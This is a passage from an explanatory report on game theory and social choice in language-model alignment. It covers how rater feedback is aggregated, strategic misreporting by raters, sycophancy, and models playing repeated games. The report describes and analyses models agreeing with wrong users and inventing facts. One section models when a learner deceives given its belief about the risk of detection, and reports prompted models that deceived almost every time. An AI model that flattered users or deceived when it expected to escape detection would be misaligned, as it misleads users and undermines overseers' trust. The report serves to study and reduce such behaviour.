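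Their proof uses a small example with two features, called detail and clarity here. Answer a has 2 units of detail and 1 of clarity, b has 1 of each, and c has neither. Sixty percent of raters give detail a weight of 1 and clarity a weight of 3, so they rank the answers a, b, c. The rest give detail a weight of −1 and ignore clarity, so they rank them c, b, a. Every comparison between neighbours in the ranking then splits 60–40, and the best fit puts equal gaps between a and b and between b and c. Since a and b are equally clear, detail alone has to account for the gap between them. The same weight on detail also accounts for the whole gap between b and c, so the fitted weights are about 0.27 for detail and 0 for clarity.

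Now add a near-copy of each answer, with the copy of c very slightly less detailed and half that amount clearer. Every rater prefers this copy to c, the majority because it is clearer and the minority because it has less detail. The reward model sees less detail and ranks it lower. (The published proof gives the majority equal weights on both features, which would make them prefer the original. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the proof contains a wrong value and that correcting it saves the theorem.)

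A more flexible reward model does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that unanimity can also fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network with limits on its weights. They conjecture that the same holds for transformers, the networks behind language models. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, they show that unanimity holds if the comparisons have equal lengths and cover all directions in feature space evenly, though majority consistency can still fail. Real comparisons are unlikely to be so even, since they come from answers that a language model happened to write.

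Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. An answer's Copeland score is the number of other answers it beats by a majority, which is 2 for A in the worked example, 1 for B and 0 for C. The rule fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the answer with the highest Copeland score among those that some set of feature weights could put there without overturning a unanimous preference. The rule satisfies both axioms and two more: an answer that most raters rank first always comes first, and a winner never loses because a rater moves it up. Ge and colleagues also prove that every weighted-sum rule based only on which answer wins each pair can violate unanimity, so majorities alone would not be enough. They present their rule as a theoretical standard for comparing methods and do not claim that it trains better chatbots.

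Another alternative is a game in which two players each pick an answer, and each player's payoff is the margin by which raters prefer that player's answer to the other's. In the worked example, both players should always pick A. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by equal margins, the equilibrium is for both players to pick each answer a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards the game's equilibrium. Gölz and colleagues show that this method achieves the best possible worst-case ratio, about s/2.

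### Impossibility theorems

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for ranking three or more options can meet four conditions at once. The conditions are that the rule works for every combination of individual rankings, respects unanimous preferences, compares any two options using only people's views of those two, and does not simply copy one person's ranking. The Borda count fails the third condition, which is why C could affect the order of A and B.

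In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to training on ratings and concludes that no unique voting rule lets developers train a model while treating every rater equally. That wording can mislead, because many rules treat raters equally, including the Borda count, and the theorem shows only that each must give up one of the other conditions. Mishra also uses Amartya Sen's theorem that giving two people each the final say on a private matter can conflict with a preference everyone shares. He infers that a democratic training process cannot let more than one rater build in private ethical views regardless of what the others want. Neither theorem is enough to predict what a particular model will write, since neither shows which condition its developer gave up.

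In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should use social choice theory to choose how they combine feedback. The theory also covers approvals, grades and judgements about whether statements are true, so a company need not restrict its raters to picking the better of two answers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) raises the difficulty that classical results concern a list of separate options, whereas a developer is choosing among settings of a model's many parameters.

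### Raters who misreport

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives raters a reason to lie. In the worked example, the majority wants A but gets B. If more than a third of the majority (a fifth of all raters) pretend to prefer C to B, B's average win rate falls below 60 percent and A comes first. The minority can respond by telling the same lie. If each group acts together and can only report honestly or tell this lie, the winners are as follows.

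| | Minority reports B, C, A (honest) | Minority reports C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| Majority reports A, B, C (honest) | B | A |
| Majority reports A, C, B | A | C |

As in Matching Pennies, no cell is an equilibrium, so the groups have to randomise. If each group's payoff is 2 for its favourite, 1 for its second choice and 0 for its last, then at equilibrium the majority rates honestly a third of the time and the minority two thirds of the time. C then wins two ninths of the time, even though every rater prefers B to C.

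Paid raters who never meet seem unlikely to coordinate on this scale, but *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single rater can do serious damage. The paper examines two research methods designed for raters with different preferences. With one of them, a rater who exaggerates a preference about a feature nobody cares about can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

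A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a classic theorem on voting to show that, in the worst case, any such method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed outcomes. With k raters, it may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average benefit. As a compromise, they fit separate feature weights to each rater and take the median for each feature. If three raters' weights for a feature are 1, 2 and 9, changing the 9 to 90 raises the average from 4 to 31 but leaves the median at 2. Under extra assumptions about the available answers and the data, the gain from lying shrinks towards zero as each rater makes more comparisons. The method requires a record of which rater made each choice, whereas standard fitting pools the choices anonymously.

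These results show what raters could gain by lying, but they are not evidence that raters do lie. Honest ratings can also train a model to behave badly, for instance when raters reward answers that agree with them.

### Evidence from real ratings and real models

Nasipuri and colleagues tested the axioms on rankings collected for the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground. In each case, five people had ranked four statements written by a language model. The researchers turned the statements into lists of 768 features and fitted a Bradley-Terry reward to 500 cases at a time. The fitted reward reversed 2.24 percent of the unanimous preferences and 22.71 percent of the other majority preferences. Their own method, which also uses weighted sums but penalises reversals directly, reduced these figures to 0.44 and 1.72 percent. The features could therefore express nearly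 all the majority preferences, and the standard fitting method caused most of the reversals. However, the researchers counted reversals on the same rankings they had used for fitting, so the results do not show which method would do better on new statements. They also tested only a simple reward on frozen features, not a trained chatbot.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many ratings for each pair of answers to open-ended questions and also found that raters often disagreed about which was better. Typical datasets have only about three ratings per item. If 60 percent of people prefer one of two answers, most of a group of three randomly chosen raters will pick the less popular answer 35 percent of the time. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) found that a small group of reward models matched the split in raters' votes more closely than is possible for a single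 reward model that always picks one side.

The broadest comparison of people's preferences with existing chatbots is a study by researchers at Meta, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). It asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among answers to everyday requests. The answers reflected different values, with some more traditional and others more secular, and some putting more weight on security and others on self-expression. The study also classified the answers that 21 open and commercial models gave to the same requests. People's choices varied widely around a balanced middle. In English, all the models leaned towards secular and self-expressive answers, and they covered only 41 percent of the human scores.

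A Borda count over a representative group should favour answers near the middle, so one would not expect it to produce this pattern. A narrow choice of candidate answers may explain it better, because raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers to each request from the same model, on average only 15 percent of the sets included a traditional answer. Asking the model to write four answers reflecting diverse values raised this to 60 percent, and training on such sets made it much easier to teach a model any of the values they tested.

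Nobody appears to have tested the Borda result on a deployed model. The mathematics describes what the fitting formula does with a given set of ratings, and the experiments show that ratings conflict and that models don't reflect the conflict. Neither shows that a particular chatbot gives a compromise answer because of the formula.

### What a company would have to disclose

An outsider who sees a closed model favour B cannot infer the raters' preferences, because the result depends on several things that companies seldom publish, such as who the raters are and how the company sampled the pairs. If 70 percent of the raters belonged to the group that likes A best, A would come first, with an average win rate of 70 percent to B's 65 percent. Sampling matters because C can decide the winner only if raters see it often enough.

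How a company handles disagreement among raters matters just as much. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. This changes the voting rule from the Borda count to the Copeland rule, which would rank A first given the same raters and pairs. A company may also replace people with written principles and ask a language model which answer follows each principle better. Hollender and Kraiczy treat these principles as the voters. The company still has to decide what happens when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

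An outsider could recruit a panel of raters, find requests for which the Borda winner and the majority's favourite differ, and check which one the model tends to give. If the model consistently favoured the Borda winners, that would be some evidence for the account, provided the panel resembled the company's raters. But how often a model gives an answer also depends on how likely it was to give that answer before this stage of training. If the original model wrote A three times as often as B, at β = 1 the trained model would still write A about 2.2 times as often as B, even though B has the higher reward. To separate the two influences, a researcher needs the model from both before and after this training. Some developers of open-weight models release both versions, but the makers of closed models do not.

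## Why models agree with users who are wrong

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) measured it by asking eleven models to prove 501 plausible but false statements. They used a language model to create the statements from 2025 mathematics competition problems, and an Olympiad medallist on the team checked and refined them. The rate at which models went along with the false statements ranged from 28.5 percent for GPT-5 to 70.1 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1.

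Weak mathematics explains some of these failures. On problems that call for a proof, GPT-5 accepted 20.8 percent of the false statements when it could solve the original problem and 47.2 percent when it could not. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 solved almost the same share of the original problems, 48.5 and 48.7 percent, and Gemini accepted a smaller share of the false statements, 37.1 percent. Petrov and colleagues also found that a small model, Qwen3-4B, disproved most of the false statements when they asked it to, which they take as evidence that the user's framing produces the false proofs. But a request to disprove a statement implies that it is false, so the model may have been agreeing with the user in both cases.

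Models also agree too readily about personal matters. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that eleven models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. If people approved of 40 actions in a hundred, the models would approve of about 60. Such questions have no answer key, so people's judgments have to serve as the standard. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, adds that a model can be polite, or admit uncertainty, without endorsing a false premise. A test that scores only how agreeable an answer sounds would fail to distinguish such answers from ones that endorse the premise.

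### When raters reward agreement

The simple explanation is that raters prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns this preference, and agreement becomes the best response to the reward. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens. They start from the idealised result of training on ratings, which weights each answer's original probability by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is again the strength of training.

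Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can agree with the user or correct the belief. If 60 percent of raters prefer the agreeing answer, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a reward higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β. A model that agreed 30 percent of the time before training will agree 39 percent of the time at β = 1 and 76 percent at β = 5. If only 40 percent of raters prefer agreement, the same training at β = 5 cuts the rate of agreement to 5 percent.

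When there are many possible agreeing and correcting answers, the effect of light training depends on the average difference in reward between the two kinds. Training can therefore favour correction even if most raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose that 55 percent of raters prefer an agreeing answer to nine of ten possible corrections, but only 5 percent prefer it to the tenth, outstanding correction. The average log-odds for agreement are then 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94 = −0.11, so the reward favours correction.

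Training also changes little when the model almost never agreed with a particular falsehood beforehand, because there are hardly any agreeing answers to reinforce. This fits the finding that GPT-5 resists false theorems better when it can solve the original problem, though there are other possible explanations.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's wrong opinion to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The researchers then sampled several answers from another model and kept the one with the highest score. Sampling more answers made the chosen one more likely to be sycophantic on questions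 where the reward favoured agreement, and more likely to be correct on the rest. The sign of the reward gap therefore predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall, as the theory requires.

Shapira and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis by Sharma and others, which found that raters were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. The Associated Press (2026) reported that participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues trusted and preferred chatbots that justified their convictions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). According to Shapira and colleagues, public accounts attribute such lapses to giving short-term preference signals too much weight.

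This account requires only one decision-maker, because the reward stays fixed while the model adapts to it. It also implies a simple remedy, which is to reward the model more for correcting a mistaken user than for agreeing.

### Best responses to a wrong picture

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, argue that rewarding honesty more than agreement can fail to stop a model from agreeing with users who are wrong. In their account, the model chooses the best response given its beliefs, but those beliefs are misspecified because the possibilities it considers leave out the true one.

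The theory comes from economics. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, illustrate it with an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. The student's performances vary at random around a fixed average, so the next one tends to be worse after a good performance and better after a bad one, whatever the instructor says. An instructor who attributes every change to the comment concludes that criticism helps and praise does harm. If performances follow a bell curve and the instructor praises everything above average, each effect appears to be about 0.8 standard deviations. The instructor then criticises more than is justified, and more data do not correct the mistake, because the instructor never considers the real explanation.

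For a single learner, let Q(y|a) be the true probability of outcome y after action a, and let Q_θ(y|a) be its probability according to picture θ. If the learner takes each action with frequency σ(a), the misfit of a picture is

K(σ, θ) = Σₐ σ(a) Σ_y Q(y|a) log[ Q(y|a) / Q_θ(y|a) ]

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, weighted by how often the learner takes each action. It measures the extra penalty, on the logarithmic scale used in pretraining, for predicting outcomes with θ instead of the true probabilities.

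A strategy σ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if every action it uses is a best response to some belief that gives weight only to the pictures with the smallest K(σ, θ). In a game with several players, each player has a set of pictures, and outcomes depend partly on the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium requires correct beliefs, not just the best-fitting ones.

Behaviour may also never settle down. *Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025) covers this case by using sets of actions. For a single learner, let Γ(A) contain every action that is a best response to some belief that best fits the data from some mixture of actions in A. The set A is self-justifying if A ⊆ Γ(A). The largest such set contains the Berk-Nash rationalizable actions, and any action the learner keeps returning to belongs to it.

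### A learner that cannot credit both answers

Xu and colleagues apply this to a model that can either agree with a user's false belief or correct it. Agreement earns a reward of 1 with probability p_S, honesty earns it with probability p_H, and the reward is otherwise 0. But the learner considers only worlds in which agreement succeeds with probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ, so it cannot represent a world in which both answers usually succeed or both usually fail.

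Let x be the share of its past answers that agreed with the user. Every outcome the learner sees has a probability of either θ or 1 − θ in its picture. Rewarded agreements and unrewarded honest answers have probability θ, so both count as evidence that agreement pays. Together they make up a share x·p_S + (1 − x)(1 − p_H) of a long record. The value of θ that best fits the record equals this share:

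θ* = x·p_S + (1 − x)(1 − p_H)

Agreement is the best response when θ* is above one half. If both reward rates are above one half, this happens when

x > (p_H − 0.5) / (p_S + p_H − 1)

Suppose agreeing with the user succeeds 60 percent of the time (p_S = 0.6) and honesty succeeds 80 percent of the time (p_H = 0.8). A learner that knows these rates is always honest. The misspecified learner believes that agreeing succeeds with probability θ* = 0.2 + 0.4x, where x is the share of its past answers that agreed, and that honesty succeeds with probability 1 − θ*. It therefore agrees once x exceeds 0.75, because θ* is then above 0.5. At x = 0.9, θ* is 0.56, so the learner expects honesty to succeed 44 percent of the time, although 80 percent of the honest answers in its record succeeded. It keeps agreeing, which moves x towards 1 and θ* towards 0.6.

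The learner's long-run behaviour depends on whether each reward rate is above or below one half.

| | p_S below 0.5 | p_S above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| p_H above 0.5 | Always honest | Always honest or always sycophantic, depending on its past |
| p_H below 0.5 | Moves between the two answers | Always sycophantic |

When both rates are low, each answer usually fails, and the learner treats every failure as evidence for the other answer. Xu and colleagues call this a cycle with no equilibrium, meaning that neither answer is an equilibrium on its own. Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game of this kind with finitely many actions has an equilibrium if the learner can mix its answers. Here, the equilibrium is the mixture at which θ* is exactly one half. With p_S = 0.2 and p_H = 0.4, for example, the learner agrees a quarter of the time.

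A learner given both rates would be honest whenever p_H exceeded p_S, which covers half of all possible pairs of rates. The misspecified learner is certain to become honest in only a quarter of them. Xu and colleagues conclude that honesty must usually earn a reward and agreement must usually fail to earn one, and that it is not enough for honesty to earn one more often than agreement does.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of the wrong picture, because the learner with the correct picture already knows both rates at the start. A learner with separate estimates for the two answers can also get stuck if it never tries honesty, since nothing in its record would contradict a low estimate for honesty. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. The wrong picture makes a clear difference only when the learner has tried both answers and still misjudges them.

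### From sycophancy to hallucination and deception

Xu and colleagues use the same equations to explain hallucination by relabelling the two answers. Agreement becomes a fluent falsehood, honesty becomes a true answer that may sound less confident, and the learner treats fluency and accuracy as a single quality. A model could therefore settle into inventing facts even if true answers earned rewards more often. Under the incentive account, by contrast, models guess because scoring rules give a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score.

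Their account of deception keeps the idea of a restricted belief but applies it to risk. Honesty earns a certain payoff V_H. Deception earns V_S if it succeeds and V_F if someone detects it, so it is worthwhile only if the learner believes that the probability of detection is below

(V_S − V_H) / (V_S − V_F)

With payoffs of 100 for successful deception, 10 for honesty and −100 for detection, deception and honesty have the same expected payoff when the risk of detection is 0.45. Suppose the true risk is higher, so that honesty is the better choice. A learner whose possible beliefs only include risks below 0.45 deceives however often it gets caught, while one whose possible beliefs only include risks above 0.45 is always honest. If the possible beliefs include risks on both sides of 0.45, honesty can last because a learner that never deceives gets no evidence about the risk, but a belief that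 the risk is lower would fit the same record.

Xu and colleagues tested this by writing the range of beliefs into the prompt. They told one version of each model that it estimated the risk of detection at less than 10 percent and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". This version deceived almost every time, even when detection was certain. A version told that the risk was above 90 percent almost never deceived, even when detection was impossible. The results show that the models followed the beliefs in their instructions, but not that models have such fixed beliefs without being told to.

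### Six model families on a grid of reward rates

In the sycophancy experiment, each model started with its own initial belief. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. At each step, the model was shown a user who held a false belief, such as that the earth is flat, and chose between "AGREE" and "CORRECT". The program then drew a reward of 0 or 1 at random, with probability p_S or p_H. Xu and colleagues prompted the model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and to check the record of its last ten steps to see what earned a reward.

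The researchers tested every combination of ten values of p_S and ten values of p_H. They ran each combination ten times with different random seeds and 50 steps per run, for a total of 50,000 choices per model. They measured how often the model agreed from about step 40 onward, and how often it switched between the two answers.

When p_H was high and p_S low, the median rate of agreement was close to zero in all six families, with little variation. When p_S was high and p_H low, the models agreed nearly all the time. When both were high, the rate of agreement varied widely, and some runs kept agreeing even though honesty was also rewarded. When both were low, the models generally switched most often. Xu and colleagues say the match with their four regions confirms the theory and rules out standard equilibrium models.

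### Where the threshold of one half comes from

The boundaries are at 0.5 because the learner assumes that the two reward rates add up to one. If it assumed instead that they add up to c, it would be indifferent when it expected each answer to succeed with probability c/2, so the boundaries would be at c/2. With c = 1.3 they would be at 0.65, and a learner facing p_S = 0.6 and p_H = 0.8 would become honest whatever its past. If the learner estimated the two rates separately and had enough experience of both answers, there would be no fixed boundaries.

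Xu and colleagues say that misspecification can take many forms and that theirs is a simple, representative one. They did not establish this form by measuring any model's beliefs. The theory predicts where behaviour should change, but the prediction depends on this choice of form, which nothing outside the experiment supports.

A learner with separate estimates for agreement and honesty could also produce boundaries near 0.5 if it had a short memory and assumed that an answer it had not tried lately would succeed half the time. It would keep giving one answer while that answer succeeded more than half the time, and try the other when it did not. When both success rates were high, it could get stuck with either answer, and when both were low, it would keep switching. This learner can represent the true rates, but it explores too little and forgets what it has learned.

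### Repeating what worked

An even simpler rule is to repeat an answer if it was just rewarded and switch if it wasn't. In the long run, a model that follows this rule agrees with the user a fraction (1 − p_H) / (2 − p_S − p_H) of the time. The table compares this fraction with the experimental results, using reward rates of 0.1 for "low" and 0.9 for "high".

| Reward rates | What the six models did | How often the rule agrees | How often the rule switches |
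|---|---|---|---|
| p_S low, p_H high | Were honest almost every time | 10% | 18% |
| p_S high, p_H low | Agreed almost every time | 90% | 18% |
| Both high | Varied widely between runs | 50% | 10% |
| Both low | Generally switched most often | 50% | 90% |

The rule produces the same pattern across the grid. When both rates are high, it repeats one answer for long runs, and when both are low, it switches almost every time. Nearer the middle of the grid, it is less decisive than the models. For example, at p_S = 0.3 and p_H = 0.7 it agrees 30 percent of the time. This falls to about 10 percent if the rule takes a majority vote over the last ten steps, where each step counts for its own answer if it earned a reward and for the other answer if it did not, with ties settled by a coin toss.

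This vote is equivalent to the misspecified learner. Rewarded agreements and unrewarded honest answers both count as votes for agreement, and θ* counts the same outcomes. With a memory of one step, the learner in *Epistemic Traps* repeats what worked and switches after a failure. With a memory of ten steps, it follows the majority of the votes. The experiment cannot show whether a model holds a belief about what users want or just habitually repeats whatever succeeds.

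An experimenter can tell two other learners apart by their choices. Suppose the record shows eight agreements, six of them rewarded, and two honest answers, both rewarded. The misspecified learner counts six outcomes out of ten in favour of agreement and agrees. A learner that keeps separate success rates calculates 75 percent for agreement and 100 percent for honesty, and it chooses honesty unless it gives the two honest answers very little weight. The experimenter could put this record in a prompt and count the agreeing and honest replies. This would test the assumption about beliefs more directly than averages over a region do.

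The short record also makes the theorems less applicable, because they describe a learner whose belief reflects the long-run frequency of its own actions. With p_S = 0.6, ten agreements in a row earn fewer than five rewards about 17 percent of the time, and the misspecified learner then switches to honesty. A learner with a ten-step memory can therefore easily leave the trap in the worked example.

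### Feedback in a prompt and feedback in training

Xu and colleagues justify giving the model its rewards in the prompt by citing research that treats learning from examples in a prompt as a form of Bayesian inference. However, sycophancy in deployed chatbots is thought to come from training, which changes the model's weights through a different mathematical process.

If a model agrees with probability x, its expected reward is x·p_S + (1 − x)·p_H. Training raises or lowers the log-odds of agreement according to the slope of this expression, which is

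x(1 − x)(p_S − p_H)

The sign depends only on which answer gets more reward. With p_S = 0.6 and p_H = 0.8, training pushes the model towards honesty from any starting point except x = 1, and 0.5 has no special role. Shapira and colleagues' condition is the same in this case, since agreement grows only if its average reward is higher.

Training can still look stuck when the model almost always agrees, because the slope at x = 0.99 is about 25 times smaller than at x = 0.5. A method that compares eight sampled answers to each question would find at least one honest answer only about 8 percent of the time, and without one it learns nothing about how honesty is rewarded. A shortage of honest samples would then explain persistent sycophancy without a wrong picture of the user. Training a small open-weight model with these reward rates, starting from 90 percent agreement, could test the two accounts.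 The misspecified learner would stay sycophantic, while ordinary training should move slowly towards honesty.

The task in the prompt also differs from ordinary sycophancy. A model that picks "AGREE" because the record shows that this answer scores well is doing what the experimenter asked, and may have no tendency to flatter. If the same map appeared when the two options were called "LEFT" and "RIGHT", the experiment would be about learning from rewards in general.

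### Sampled answers as respondents

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses a different game to train against sycophancy without needing the right answers. The players are 64 answers that one model gives to the same question. The reward is the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004 as a way to get honest answers from people when nobody can check them.

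Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how often the others will give it. The information score for answer k is log(x̄_k / ȳ_k), where x̄_k is the answer's actual frequency and ȳ_k is the geometric mean of the predictions. If everyone expects 60 percent to say "false" and 70 percent do, the score is log(0.7/0.6) = 0.15 for "false" and log(0.3/0.4) = −0.29 for "true". A second score rewards accurate predictions. The method works because people who hold an opinion tend to predict a higher frequency for it than people who don't, so honest opinions turn out more common than the group predicted.

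To apply this to a model, Mytsyk and colleagues assume that each sampled answer starts from a private signal, drawn at random from the model's own leaning on the question. An honest answer reports the signal, and a sycophantic one repeats the user's view whatever the signal is. They prove that in a large enough group honest answers score higher on average, even when some of the others are sycophantic. However, a group that unanimously repeats and predicts the user's view scores zero, which gives training no basis for correcting it. A group in which every answer reverses its signal can score as high as an honest group. They do not prove that training will reduce sycophancy.

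In the main experiment, the open-weight model SmolLM3-3B answered a hundred true/false questions with and without a user's opinion. Adding the opinion changed 23 percent of its answers before training and 4 percent afterwards. Its accuracy when the opinion was included rose from 80 to 93 percent. Training on the correct answers instead gave almost the same result, with 5 percent of answers changing.

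Four other small models responded less well. On the same questions with the ordinary prompt, the share of changed answers fell by 9 percentage points for Phi-3, though the researchers had used the correct answers to choose which stage of its training to keep. The share rose slightly for the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, but these increases could be due to chance. All five models resisted repeated pressure for longer in a multi-turn test, and the improvement was statistically significant for three.

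Changing the reward tested how well the game explains the success. When Mytsyk and colleagues rewarded only the information score, SmolLM3 gave the same answer to everything, which they had expected because nothing kept the predictions accurate. But rewarding only the prediction score cut the share of changed answers by 14 points, even though that score does not depend on the model's answer. They offer two possible reasons but test neither. The prompt said that surprisingly common answers would earn a reward, which may itself have discouraged agreement. Alternatively, majority answers may also have come with better predictions.

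Results from other truth-telling games were just as hard to reconcile with the theory. Robust Bayesian truth serum makes honesty an equilibrium even in small groups, which the original does not guarantee, yet training with it raised the share of changed answers by 11 points. Training with peer truth serum, whose guarantee is weaker, reduced the share by 15 points. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that larger rewards for rarer answers reduce sycophancy, but they present this as a conjecture, since each experiment ran once and the rewards also differed in how noisy they were. The success of the prediction score alone is also evidence against the conjecture.

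So the truth serum can be a useful reward without being a good description of the model. The 64 answers come from one set of weights, not from players who choose strategies. The training method reinforces whichever answers score above the group's average, and would do so even if there were no private signals. The result also doesn't support one account of where sycophancy comes from over the other. In the theory, honest answers in a mixed group score above zero on average and sycophantic ones below, so the reward both scores honesty higher than sycophancy, as the plain account requires, and penalises agreement, as Xu and colleagues recommend.

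## How models play simple games with stated payoffs

In the cases so far, someone outside the model had to work out or assume what it stood to gain. An experimenter can avoid this by listing the options in the prompt, stating the points for each combination of choices and asking for one choice. If the game has several rounds, each later prompt also includes the history of play. The experimenter collects many choices, compares them with the Nash equilibrium and fits a model of limited rationality to the differences. Economists developed this approach, called behavioural game theory, to study people, who depart from equilibrium in regular ways.

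Models don't always play for the payoffs they are given. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?*, divide rational play into having clear preferences, forming a belief about the other player and choosing the best action. Early models struggled even with preferences. When told to favour the other player's income over their own, GPT-3 picked the right split of money once in 30 attempts and GPT-4 picked it every time.

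### Noisy choice and limited depth

Quantal response describes a player who makes mistakes, but makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In its most common form, the probability of choosing option a is

P(a) = exp(λ·u(a)) / Σ_b exp(λ·u(b))

Here u(a) is the expected payoff of a, given the player's belief about the others, and λ measures precision. If two options are worth 3 and 5 points, a player with λ = 0 picks the better one half the time. At λ = 0.5 this rises to 73 percent, and at λ = 2 to 98 percent. The formula is softmax with stated payoffs in place of logits, so choices can contradict it, as they would if a model regularly preferred the 3 points.

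In a quantal response equilibrium, every player chooses in this noisy way and correctly expects the others to do the same. The table shows this equilibrium for the lopsided game of Matching Pennies from the start of the report, in which the Matcher wins the most when both players pick Heads.

| Precision λ | Matcher's Heads, prize of 3 | Matcher's Heads, prize of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 55% |
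| 1 | 47% | 37% |
| Unlimited (Nash equilibrium) | 33% | 20% |

Very noisy players pick Heads more often when its prize rises, as common sense suggests, and precise players pick it less often.

Level-k reasoning describes a player who thinks only a few steps ahead. In the standard example, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever is closest to two thirds of the average. A level-0 player picks at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to pick 33.3 and picks 22.2. Players at higher levels pick numbers closer to zero, which is the Nash equilibrium.

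*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that people's first guesses cluster near 37, while language models in a 2025 study guessed around 18, which is between levels 2 and 3. Deeper reasoning does not always produce a better guess. If people average 37, the winning number is two-thirds of that, about 24.7, and a level-2 guess of 22.2 is closer than 18.

*CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimated levels for six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from their choices in fifteen games. It treated each model as a mixture of levels and chose the weights that made the model's choices most probable. The average levels ran from 0.66 to 1.13, and showing the models the full history of play raised all six averages. But the estimates depended on the theory used to fit them. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest level when players were assumed to expect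 opponents exactly one level below them, but fell to third, well behind GPT-4o and Gemini, when players were assumed to expect a mixture of all lower levels.

### GPT-4 in ten-round games

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B played one another in 1,224 games. Each game lasted ten rounds and had two players, with two options each. The prompt stated all the payoffs and the number of rounds, and it labelled the options with neutral letters such as J and F.

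A model's score was its points divided by the most it could have earned if both players had acted in its favour. GPT-4 had the highest overall score, 0.854. It scored 0.992 in "win–win" games, which have an obvious best choice for both players, and 0.871 in the Prisoner's Dilemma family. It did worse in families where players want different outcomes, such as "biased" games (0.798). The scores depend partly on each family's payoffs, so comparing models is safer than comparing families.

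Akata and colleagues then looked closely at a Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| Defect | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

Defecting earns more in any single round, whatever the other player does. If both players know that round ten is the last, both should defect in it. Cooperating in round nine therefore cannot lead the other player to cooperate in round ten, so both should defect in round nine too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round.

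GPT-4 instead cooperated until the other player defected, then defected for the rest of the game. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger.

| Opponent | What GPT-4 did | GPT-4's points | Points for always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Cooperated in all ten rounds | 80 | 100 |
| Always defects | Cooperated once, then defected | 45 | 50 |
| Defects once, then cooperates | Cooperated once, then defected | 90 | 95 |
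| Another GPT-4 | Cooperated in all ten rounds | 80 | 55 |

Akata and colleagues call GPT-4 "particularly unforgiving and selfish" in these games. "Unforgiving" fits the table, but a purely selfish player following backward induction would never have cooperated, whereas GPT-4 cooperated before it began defecting. As they point out, its endless defection agrees with the equilibrium. GPT-4 did not change its behaviour in the last round.

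GPT-4 played unforgivingly regardless of the order and names of the options, the currency and the cover story, but information about the opponent changed its play. When told that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it began cooperating again after a defection. When told that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round.

### Taking turns

Battle of the Sexes is a game about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. If both choose football, one gets 10 points and the other 7. If both choose ballet, the points are reversed, and if they choose differently, both get nothing. People often settle into taking turns.

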